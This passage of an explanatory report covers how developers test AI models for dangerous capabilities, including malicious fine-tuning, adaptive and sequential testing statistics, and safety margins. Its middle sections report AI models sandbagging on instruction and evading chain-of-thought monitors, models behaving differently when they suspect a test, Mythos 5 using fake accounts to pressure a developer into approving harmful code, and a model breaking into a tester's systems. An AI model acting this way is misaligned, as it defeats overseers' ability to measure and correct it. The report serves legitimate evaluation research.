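| Errors in published lab protocols | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48% | 63% | 36% |

The adjustment ranges from 4 to 27 percentage points, so no single correction would work for every test. It changes the result only on the 60-question hands-on knowledge test, where the scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Astra would have needed to get 10 of those 16 right to reach the threshold. It got 38 of the other 44 right, so it would probably have reached the threshold unless the refused questions were much harder.

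Counting refusals as correct gives an upper bound on the model's score, which makes false alarms more likely. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra before its release, instead excludes refused questions. This gives a better estimate if the refused questions are about as hard as the rest, but one that is too high if the model refuses mainly the hard ones.

The cleaner solution is to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. OpenAI reports results for such a version of Astra on three of its tests for Critical biological capability. That version did slightly worse than the ordinary Astra on one test and slightly better on the other two, and it stayed on the safe side of all three thresholds. Refusals therefore don't explain Astra's low scores on these tests.

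### Fine-tuning gpt-oss to find its worst case

Users can also improve a model after its release. This is most worrying for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, because the developer can't withdraw them or add safeguards later. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as a capable attacker could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning.

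They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and millions of dollars for computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging its general ability. They then trained it on specialist data and on using a web browser for biology, and on 264 hacking challenges for cybersecurity.

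On long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored about 0% because it always refused. The fine-tuned model scored above the experts' baseline of roughly 20%. The first score measured the model's willingness to answer and gave developers no information about its knowledge. The researchers attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser, so an attacker could get much of the benefit without expert biological data. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

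In cybersecurity, the same effort achieved little. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, and browsing seldom helped it. It failed mainly for general reasons, such as managing time poorly and giving up on promising approaches. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain. Other methods, such as training it on solved examples or having it choose among several next steps, added four points at most.

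Repeated attempts would help an attacker more. The researchers estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 tries at each. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching a copy of some software for flaws, but would probably be noticed making them on a live system. A test that allows one attempt could therefore be a fair measure of attacks on live systems but underestimate what the model can do with a copy of the software.

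OpenAI judged the model by comparing these results with those of its own o3, which it had already placed below High in both fields. The fine-tuned model did worse than o3 on every internal test but one, where it scored one point higher. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after this fine-tuning.

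This is much stronger evidence than a test of the released version would have been. The comparison was also cautious, because the researchers didn't give o3 the same fine-tuning. But the conclusion depends on o3 being placed correctly. If o3's scores already corresponded to meaningful help for a novice, a model just below o3 could be dangerous too. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology only the month before, so o3's margin below the threshold may have been small.

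Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they may not have found the model's limit. Their training data were limited, their software was simple, and they didn't try restoring the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training. Few attackers, however, had training methods as good as OpenAI's. The study gives a reasonable estimate of what a strong attacker could have done in 2025, but better methods developed since then can be applied to the same weights.

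### Underperformance on purpose

Refusals are easy to see, and testers can fix a poor prompt. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is harder to deal with because the model may make its failures look like a real lack of ability.

OpenAI tested whether Astra could score below its ability by instructing it to. On a public multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. That drop of about 16 points is larger than the 12-point gap that made a miss more likely than not in the worked example.

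OpenAI then used a second AI system to look for signs of sandbagging in Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, this monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions on which Astra had sandbagged, and on a software engineering test it caught none. It caught nearly all such questions when the model being monitored was GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra.

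A monitor can be useful even if it detects sandbagging on only a small share of questions. Astra's score dropped by 16 points on a 400-question test, which means it gave wrong answers to at least 60 questions it could have answered correctly. A monitor that caught one in ten of these would flag about six, enough to prompt a closer look if it seldom flags honest mistakes. This doesn't help if the monitor catches nothing, as on the software test. AISI has compared ten other methods of detecting sandbagging.

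Astra's reasoning has also become less informative to read in general. Researchers can measure a model's control over its reasoning by giving it arbitrary rules, such as avoiding certain words while it thinks. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed such rules 61% of the time, compared with 16% for Sol. AISI found that Astra's reasoning is compressed and contains more unclear phrases, though people can generally still follow it.

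Without writing down any reasoning, Astra can also solve competition maths problems that AISI estimates take people about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for Sol. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would make its figure too high.

When OpenAI asked Astra to solve hard maths problems secretly while working on something else, a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions always noticed. Astra apparently can't hide long reasoning inside unrelated text. This is reassuring about complicated plots, but less so about tests, because getting a multiple-choice question wrong on purpose takes very little reasoning.

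These findings show what Astra can do when told to, and OpenAI stresses that they come mainly from such adversarial tests. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS of a December 2025 AISI report, says that AISI had found models able to sandbag when prompted but no evidence that they did so spontaneously. That report predates Astra, and spontaneous sandbagging becomes harder to detect as models get better at hiding it.

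### What it means when a model suspects a test

Models now often mention in their reasoning that they may be in a test. In December 2026, AISI reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model chooses to behave. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41% of its samples, and in 51% at the highest reasoning setting.

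These figures don't show that either model underperformed. A model could suspect it is being tested and still try its hardest, as students usually do in exams. "Considered" could also cover anything from a passing thought to a firm belief. Both figures come from tests of behaviour, where a model that wanted to look good would follow the rules more carefully. To look safe on a test of dangerous abilities, it would instead have to fail tasks it could solve. Astra did much better than Sol on most hacking tests, so a model that often suspects it is being tested can still score highly.

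Showing that suspicion matters requires comparing a model's behaviour with and without it. OpenAI did this with a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks. Astra voiced suspicion in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol, and received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. The gap didn't shrink when OpenAI left out the tasks on which either model had voiced suspicion, as Astra received about 57% fewer flags on the rest. This is fairly good evidence that suspicion doesn't explain the improvement, although it can't rule out suspicion that the models didn't put into words.

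The comparison is much harder at 96%. In a test with 500 cases, only 20 would be left in which the model had not raised the possibility, and those 20 might be unusual in other ways.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an AISI evaluation in which Mythos 5 pressured a real software developer to approve harmful code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this reflects better training or greater awareness of being tested. Apollo drew no firm conclusion from Astra's low rates of misbehaviour, partly because Astra often suspected it was being tested and partly because Apollo had only three days for its evaluation.

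Knowing that it is monitored can change what a model writes. In one of OpenAI's experiments, Astra wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor would read it. In the sandbagging experiment, a similar notice made no clear difference, and Astra hid its underperformance only when told to. The effect evidently varies between tests, so a developer would have to measure it on the capability tests used to place a model above or below the threshold.

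### Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities

Anthropic had to address these possibilities in its August 2026 Risk Report, which assesses whether its models might cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the abilities a model would need to do harm unnoticed. *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this the most important claim in Anthropic's argument.

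Anthropic argues that the faults it knows about should cause little harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour. It bases the second claim partly on experience with earlier models and partly on its alignment tests. It considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. Its argument therefore depends heavily on the models lacking either the ability or the inclination to do serious harm covertly.

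Anthropic lists the main weaknesses itself. Its models might have stronger covert capabilities or suspect that they are being tested more often than it believes, and their abilities might change suddenly as models get larger. Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment. Its review might catch errors in the reasoning, but it is hardly independent evidence about whether Claude is hiding anything.

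METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

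Their conclusion depends on placing the models correctly. If a model can do more than its tests suggest, the main reason for considering the risk low disappears, and METR found the other reasons weak. Capability tests are least trustworthy for models with harmful aims, which are also the models whose limited capabilities matter most. Such models might have a strong reason to hide their abilities, which well-meaning models have little reason to do.

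Still, a large hidden ability seems unlikely for the models of mid-2026. Training rewards models for solving hard problems, so a model that consistently held back would tend to lose that habit. To keep the ability hidden, it would also have to hold back in the ordinary work that Anthropic's staff and many outside users rely on it for. A narrower gap is more plausible, such as underperformance on a few tests that a model recognises as sensitive.

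Jurkovic and colleagues couldn't check for such a gap. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR later found that the July models may already have crossed the threshold for automated research. That finding doesn't contradict the review's conclusion, because the threshold doesn't measure the ability to act covertly, but it does show that the models' capabilities were not clearly limited in every respect that matters.

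### Scores that are too high

Systematic error can also cause false alarms. Suppose a model can solve 40% of tasks, but a fifth of the test's tasks have leaked into its training data and it gets all of those right. It would score 52% on average. With a cut score of 50% and 100 tasks, the company would place the model above the threshold about 70% of the time, compared with 3% if nothing had leaked. With 1,000 tasks, the false alarm rate would rise to 93%.

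A model can also pick up hints about the answers during a test. In a test that OpenAI has since retired, models had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. They weren't supposed to know how many would bind, but some interim versions of Astra inferred from a label OpenAI had left in the test software that exactly one would. The hint didn't cause a false alarm, since the finished Astra scored 0%.

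Some models cheat more actively. AISI accidentally made one hacking test impossible to solve. The model being tested ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert. AISI uses an automated monitor to search its test records for cheating, but treats the number of cases it finds as a lower bound.

Testers usually discard points that a model gained by cheating, because the model didn't solve the task they set. This can prevent false alarms, but in a hacking test it could also cause testers to miss a real danger. A model that breaks into the grading system instead of finding the intended flaw has still broken into a computer system, which is the ability the test is meant to detect.

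## Designing a test to decide about one model

Most AI benchmarks give every model the same tasks so that people can compare the scores. A test that only has to place one candidate above or below a cut score can work differently. An example is the NCLEX, the exam nurses in the United States must pass to get a licence.

### How the nursing exam decides

Under the current rules in Pearson's *2026 NCLEX® Examination Candidate Bulletin* (2026), candidates answer between 85 and 150 questions in at most five hours. After each answer, a computer re-estimates the candidate's ability and picks a question she has about a 50% chance of getting right, while keeping to a fixed mix of topics. Once she has answered 85 questions, the exam ends as soon as a 95% interval around her estimated ability lies wholly above or wholly below the passing standard.

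Some candidates' results never meet the 95% requirement. After 150 questions, the computer drops that requirement and passes anyone whose final estimate is at or above the standard. It does the same if time runs out, except that a candidate who has answered fewer than 85 questions fails.

*2025 NCLEX® Examination Statistics* (2026), published by NCSBN, the council of nursing boards that owns the exam, gives results for American-educated candidates taking the registered nurse exam for the first time. They answered 103 questions on average, with 59.1% stopping at the minimum and 20.5% going on to the maximum. Estimated decision consistency was 0.90. The extra questions go to candidates near the pass mark, and for many of them even the maximum number doesn't establish with 95% certainty which side of the mark they are on.

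An AI developer could copy most of these rules but should change the last one. An NCLEX candidate who is still borderline after 150 questions is passed or failed on the best estimate of their ability. A developer worried about missed dangers should instead treat a model as above the capability threshold if the test ends without a clear result.

### Why even odds are the most informative

Adaptive exams rely on item response theory, which describes candidates and questions on a common scale. In its two-parameter version, the chance that a candidate answers a question correctly is

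P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the candidate's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The units are logits, or logarithms of odds. If a is 1, a candidate whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance, one who is 0.4 logits better has a 60% chance, and one who is 2 logits better has an 88% chance. METR's time horizon curve is the same formula with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty.

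The information that one question provides about a candidate is

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With a equal to 1, a question provides 0.25 units at even odds, 0.09 if the candidate has a 90% chance, and 0.01 if she has a 99% chance. The intuition is that a correct answer to a question she was almost certain to get right tells the examiner hardly anything. A wrong answer would be informative, but it rarely happens.

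So task difficulty matters a great deal when deciding whether a model is above or below a single cut. The next table compares three tests, each with 100 independent tasks. The last column shows how often each test would miss a model 0.4 logits above the cut. Such a model would solve 60% of tasks whose difficulty is exactly at the cut.

| Difficulty of the 100 tasks | Standard error at the cut | Number of tasks at the cut that would be as informative | Chance of missing the model |
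|---|---|---|---|
| All at the cut | 0.20 logits | 100 | 2% |
| Spread evenly from 4 logits below the cut to 4 above | 0.29 logits | 48 | 8% |
| Spread evenly from 8 logits below the cut up to the cut | 0.40 logits | 25 | 16% |

The last row resembles a general benchmark on which a dangerous model would score near the top. Three quarters of the effort goes into learning things that don't affect the decision.

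### Stopping when the answer is clear

The NCLEX checks its interval after every question, which gives a borderline candidate many chances to pass or fail by luck, so its error rate near the pass mark is higher than a 95% interval suggests. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which controls for this. An appendix to *DKVE* (2026), a paper on encrypted messaging, sets out the rule.

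The tester chooses two abilities, one clearly below the cut and one clearly above it. After each task, she calculates how many times likelier the results so far would be from the more able model than from the less able one. She stops and places the model

- above the cut when the logarithm of that ratio reaches log((1 − β) ÷ α)
- below the cut when it falls to log(β ÷ (1 − α))

where α is the accepted chance of a false alarm and β the accepted chance of a missed danger.

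Suppose a clearly safe model solves 40% of the tasks, a clearly dangerous one solves 60%, and the developer accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm but only a 1% chance of a missed danger. Each success multiplies the likelihood ratio of dangerous to safe by 1.5, and each failure divides it by 1.5, so the tester only has to track the difference between successes and failures. She places the model above the danger threshold once successes outnumber failures by 6, and below it once failures outnumber successes by 12.

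| True success rate | Chance of being placed above | Average number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.6% | 30 |
| 40% | 9% | 52 |
| 50% | 67% | 72 |
| 52% | 81% | 64 |
| 60% | 99.3% | 29 |
| 70% | Over 99.9% | 15 |

A fixed-length test would need nearly 90 tasks to do as well at both 40% and 60%. But the promised error rates hold only at those two abilities. A model with a true rate of 52% is above a cut of 50%, but this test misses it 19% of the time.

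Lewis and Sheehan (1990), in *Using Bayesian Decision Theory to Design a Computerized Mastery Test*, replaced the accepted error rates with losses. Their exam gives questions in small batches. After each batch, the computer calculates the expected loss from passing the candidate, failing her, or giving another batch, and chooses the option with the lowest. In a simulated professional certification exam, this halved the average test length without reducing accuracy.

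As an example of such a test, assume again that an AI model solves either 40% or 60% of tasks, and that both rates are equally likely beforehand. A false alarm carries a loss of 1 unit, a missed danger a loss of 20, and each batch of ten tasks a loss of 0.1. The developer has four batches available.

| Tasks so far | Solved | Probability that the model is above | Expected cost of "below" | Expected cost of "above" | Expected cost of one more batch, then deciding |
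|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 16% | 3.30 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 7 | 8% | 1.61 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 10 | 1.7% | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.36 |

Continuing the test has the lowest expected loss after 10 and 20 tasks, but after 30 it is better to stop and place the model below the threshold. Under Wald's rule with the error rates above, testing would continue past 30 tasks, because failures outnumber successes by only ten.

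Stopping early saves little money on an automated benchmark, which a developer can run in parallel overnight. It saves much more when specialists have to grade each answer, or when one attempt takes a day, as some of OpenAI's attempts on a browser did. Stopping early also leaves unused tasks for the next decision.

Both methods assume independent tasks. If a tester used four near-identical versions of each problem in Wald's test, a model could reach a lead of 6 by solving just two problems. The running count should therefore include each problem only once.

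Researchers already use adaptive tests on language models, but mostly to measure ability rather than to decide whether it exceeds a threshold. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on medical questions, and one of its rules ended the test once the standard error was small enough. That rule is sensible for ranking models, but for a decision it uses more tasks than necessary on models far from the threshold and stops too soon for models near it. With a standard error of 0.3 logits, a model 0.2 logits above the threshold would still be placed below it about a quarter of the time.

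The choice of tasks differs too. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) contrasts the standard adaptive test, which picks the most informative question at the candidate's estimated ability, with mastery testing, which picks the most informative question at the nearest cutoff. With only one cutoff, mastery testing hardly needs to adapt its questions, so the developer can draw tasks at random from a pool of suitable difficulty and stop when the result is clear.

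### A test for one model and a test for a trend

| | To follow a trend | To decide about one model |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of tasks | From very easy to very hard, so that old and new models both get mixed results | Mostly near the cut |
| Number of tasks | The same for every model | As many as the decision needs, up to a maximum |
| Reuse | The same tasks each time, so that scores stay comparable | A fresh, equivalent set for each decision |
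| Cut score and error costs | Not needed | Fixed before the test |
| Main result | A rate of growth | A placement and the probability that it is wrong |

A developer can make equivalent problem sets by writing one large pool and splitting it at random, keeping similar problems in the same set. It can use one set while developing the model, another for the decision and a third for a retest. The NCLEX similarly never shows repeat candidates a question they have already seen.

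Retests need a limit, because each one gives a dangerous model another chance to be cleared. If it has a 10% chance of scoring below the cut on each test, it has a 27% chance of doing so at least once in three tests.

Ruling a capability out and ruling it in also call for different tests. A rule-out test can use fairly easy tasks that any dangerous model should manage. If a model at the threshold would solve 90% of such tasks, it would solve 14 or fewer out of 20 only about 1% of the time, while a model that solves half of them would do so 98% of the time. Twenty tasks are therefore enough to rule out the capability in a model that weak. A high score is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous, because the tasks cover only what an attacker needs first. A rule-in test needs realistic tasks that are hard to solve without the dangerous ability.

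The two tests also fail for different reasons. Refusals, poor prompting and sandbagging can make a rule-out test clear a dangerous model, so testers should spend most of their elicitation effort on that test. A rule-in test is more vulnerable to leaked answers and accidental shortcuts.

A model may be able to cause the same harm in several ways. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* argues that a model poses a given risk if it has any one combination of abilities sufficient to cause the harm. To rule out the danger, a developer has to rule out every such combination. With five independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, a harmless model would trigger at least one alarm 23% of the time, so the developer should allow for this when setting each test's cutoff.

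Irregular also recommends choosing a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and reporting the difficulty at which the model's success falls to that rate. A low rate makes sense for attacks that someone can repeat, but tasks that a borderline model solves only 10% of the time provide little information. Allowing seven attempts per task would help, because a model with a 10% chance on each independent attempt would succeed at least once 52% of the time.

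A cut score fixed in advance can still be revised later. NCSBN's directors review the NCLEX standard every three years, or when the exam's content changes, with advice from a panel of judges and surveys of employers and educators. In April 2026, they kept the registered nurse standard where it had been since 2013. A developer could also review its thresholds on a schedule, rather than when a particular model is about to be tested. At each review, it should also write down how bad each of the two errors is relative to the other, since the guard band depends on that.

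Finally, the developer should publish the probability that the placement is wrong. NCSBN's *Reliability of the NCLEX® examinations*, an older description of the exam, gives a simple formula:

probability of being above = Φ((estimated ability − cut) ÷ standard error)

Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given value. If a model solves 45 of 100 tasks set at the cut, its estimate is 0.2 logits below the cut with a standard error of 0.2, which gives 16%, the same as the flat prior gave earlier. NCSBN calculates this for each candidate but publishes only an average of the consistency figures. A developer deciding about one model should publish that model's own figure and the prior behind it.

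### What 192 models showed about adaptive tests and sandbagging

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) is the largest application of these methods to AI safety tests so far. It fitted the two-parameter formula to the answers of 192 language models to 5,255 questions from eight benchmarks. The benchmarks measured how models behave, such as whether they refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones that look harmful, and tell the truth, but none measured a dangerous capability.

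To test the method fairly, the researchers chose questions using three quarters of the models and tried them on the remaining models. On three benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions were enough to estimate the full score, with 18 to 34% less error than ten random questions. This cut the cost of running those benchmarks by 97 to 99%.

The advantage of adaptive selection over random questions shrank quickly as the tests got longer. With 25 questions it was 4 to 21%, and with 50, random questions did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. So a developer that can run a few hundred tasks would gain little from this kind of adaptive selection for reproducing an overall score. The study didn't test how accurately the methods place a model above or below a threshold. Concentrating tasks should help more for that purpose.

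The same formula can reveal suspicious answers. If a model fails easy questions but answers hard ones correctly, its pattern of results is improbable at any ability level, and a person-fit statistic measures how improbable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every question or only on some. They set the person-fit test to flag 10% of honest models.

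| What the model was told to do | Flagged by person-fit | Flagged by person-fit or a change from its earlier ability |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbag only on some questions | 90 to 97% | 94 to 97% |
| Sandbag on every question | 35% | 94 to 97% |

The second method compares a model's result on 40 questions with an earlier estimate of its ability. It works well for checking if a model has changed since an earlier test, but a developer testing a new model for the first time has no honest earlier result to compare with. The developer would have to rely on person-fit, which missed most models that sandbagged on every question. The models tested were also following simple instructions to sandbag, and the researchers warn that models trained to deceive might be harder to catch.

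Person-fit checks also conflict with the advice to put all tasks near the cut, because they detect deliberate underperformance through surprising failures on easy tasks. A developer could add 20 tasks that a model at the cut would solve 95% of the time. An honest model at the cut would fail four or more of them only 2% of the time, while a model of the same ability that refused a fifth of all tasks would do so 74% of the time. The 20 extra tasks seem well worth adding, even though a cleverer model could avoid detection by solving all the easy ones.

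### Margins for models that keep improving

A guard band calculated from random error covers only the uncertainty in one test. The developer must also consider how much models will improve before the next test. Google's original 2024 framework therefore set alert thresholds at a level where a model might reach the danger threshold before the next round of tests. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the danger threshold. It responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards.

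A developer can roughly calculate how far below the danger threshold to set its alert threshold. Suppose it tests every three months, time horizons double every 131 days and the danger threshold is 40 hours. Horizons would grow by a factor of about 1.6 between tests, so the alert threshold should be no higher than 25 hours. If the upper end of the measurement's uncertainty interval is twice the estimate, the developer should halve the alert threshold to about 12 hours.

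The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, also calls for a safety margin. Developers that sign it agree to set criteria in advance for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Their margin has to allow for improvements after the assessment, weak elicitation and safeguards that people might get around. This covers more sources of error than a guard band does, but the code doesn't specify how wide the margin should be, so two developers could both follow it and place the same model on different sides of a danger threshold.

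Testing can also lag behind a threshold because nobody has written hard enough tests. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, simulated this with a danger scale from 0 to 10 and a threshold at 5. AI systems become one unit more dangerous in each period. Each part of the scale has a sensitivity, which describes how readily the tests there detect a danger that the systems have reached. The chance of never noticing that a system has crossed the threshold is

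chance of missing the crossing = e^(−total sensitivity between the threshold and the top of the scale)

The published results fit a sensitivity of 2 per unit for a strong testing programme and 0.5 for a weak one. If sensitivity is constant, the weak programme misses the crossing 8% of the time (e^(−0.5 × 5)). When it detects the crossing, it takes 1.5 periods on average, compared with 0.5 for the strong programme.

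In a second scenario, testers have few tests above level 6, and sensitivity there drops to 0.1. The weak programme misses the crossing 41% of the time and the strong one 9%. If the threshold is above the level where tests become scarce, both programmes can miss the crossing more than 80% of the time. A programme that tests heavily above level 6 but very little just above the threshold detects the crossing about one period later than it would with constant sensitivity.

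A developer should therefore put some tasks a little above the cut as well as at it, even though those above it add less to the decision about today's model. The simulation uses illustrative numbers and assumes that tests never produce false alarms. False alarms could make the lag worse, because a developer under pressure to release a model may dismiss a real warning as another false one. Bova and colleagues list this among the barriers to effective testing.

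### Too few models and more than one ability

NCSBN can choose suitable questions for the NCLEX because it tries each one on a large sample of candidates before it counts towards a score. AI developers have far fewer test-takers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and fitted the formula to each. On the two benchmarks they report, the 25 questions that seemed to discriminate best in one half kept only 28 to 38% of their apparent discrimination in the other. Statistical assumptions that pulled extreme values towards the average raised this to 68 to 76%. A developer would have much less data than the study did, because only a few models are near any danger threshold.

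This is a good reason not to rely on precise estimates of each task's difficulty, but a weaker objection to testing near the cut score. If specialists assemble a pool of roughly suitable tasks and the developer draws from it at random, the binomial calculation still gives a valid standard error even if the specialists misjudged some difficulties, though the test is then less efficient. Specialists would still have to judge what score a dangerous model would get on that pool, as they do for any cut score.

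Basic item response theory also assumes that a single ability explains the results. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found that this assumption fails for HarmBench, one of the eight benchmarks above, in results from 81 models. A single scale predicted held-out answers clearly worse than three separate scales for direct requests, requests inside longer scenarios and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The copyright scale differed most from the others, probably because reproducing a text depends on what a model has memorised. Without the copyright requests, two scales still predicted better than one, but by much less.

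A test of dangerous biology capabilities might combine knowledge of viruses and skill at troubleshooting experiments into one score. A model could then have an unremarkable overall score even if it was strong enough in one of these areas to remove an attacker's main bottleneck. Evaluators can avoid this by using a separate test and cutoff score for each bottleneck, but then each test has to be shorter or the whole programme becomes more expensive.

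### Ageing tasks and delayed models

Tasks near the cut soon become less useful because models improve past them and answers leak into training data. Of the four datasets Stewart and colleagues used to look for a tendency to refuse harmful requests, three had average pass rates between 92 and 94%, so they hardly distinguished between current models. The NCLEX's makers continually replace its questions, and they include new, unscored ones in every exam to learn how difficult they are. A developer could likewise include new, unscored tasks each time it tests a model, though it would have to keep the tasks and the model's answers out of later training data.

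People who want useful models released quickly can fairly object to margins, fresh tasks and a default verdict of "above", since each adds expense or false alarms. The objection is strongest if every false alarm causes a long delay. A developer can shorten the delay by having a second equivalent test ready and by starting with safeguards that are easy to reverse. It can also make the test more precise, which reduces both false alarms and misses. If a model is actually far below the threshold, a sequential test takes little time and rarely raises a false alarm. The extra testing and false alarms therefore mostly affect models close to the threshold, where caution is easiest to justify.

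### When precision stops helping

None of these methods helps if the tasks don't represent the danger. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes an earlier review that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. In one case, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. Caban adds that graders can agree perfectly even when the input they are grading is distorted.

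A developer can include this uncertainty in the probability it reports. Suppose specialists think the link between test score and real danger could be off by about half a logit in either direction. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives the following result for a model that solves 45% of tasks set at the cut.

| Independent tasks | Probability of being above, random error only | Probability of being above, with uncertainty about the proxy |
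|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 35% |
| 400 | 2% | 35% |

Increasing the number of tasks from 100 to 400 makes the model look almost certainly safe if the developer counts only random error, but it changes almost nothing once the developer also counts uncertainty about how test scores relate to what an attacker could do. The money would be better spent on reducing that uncertainty, for example through a trial with real people.
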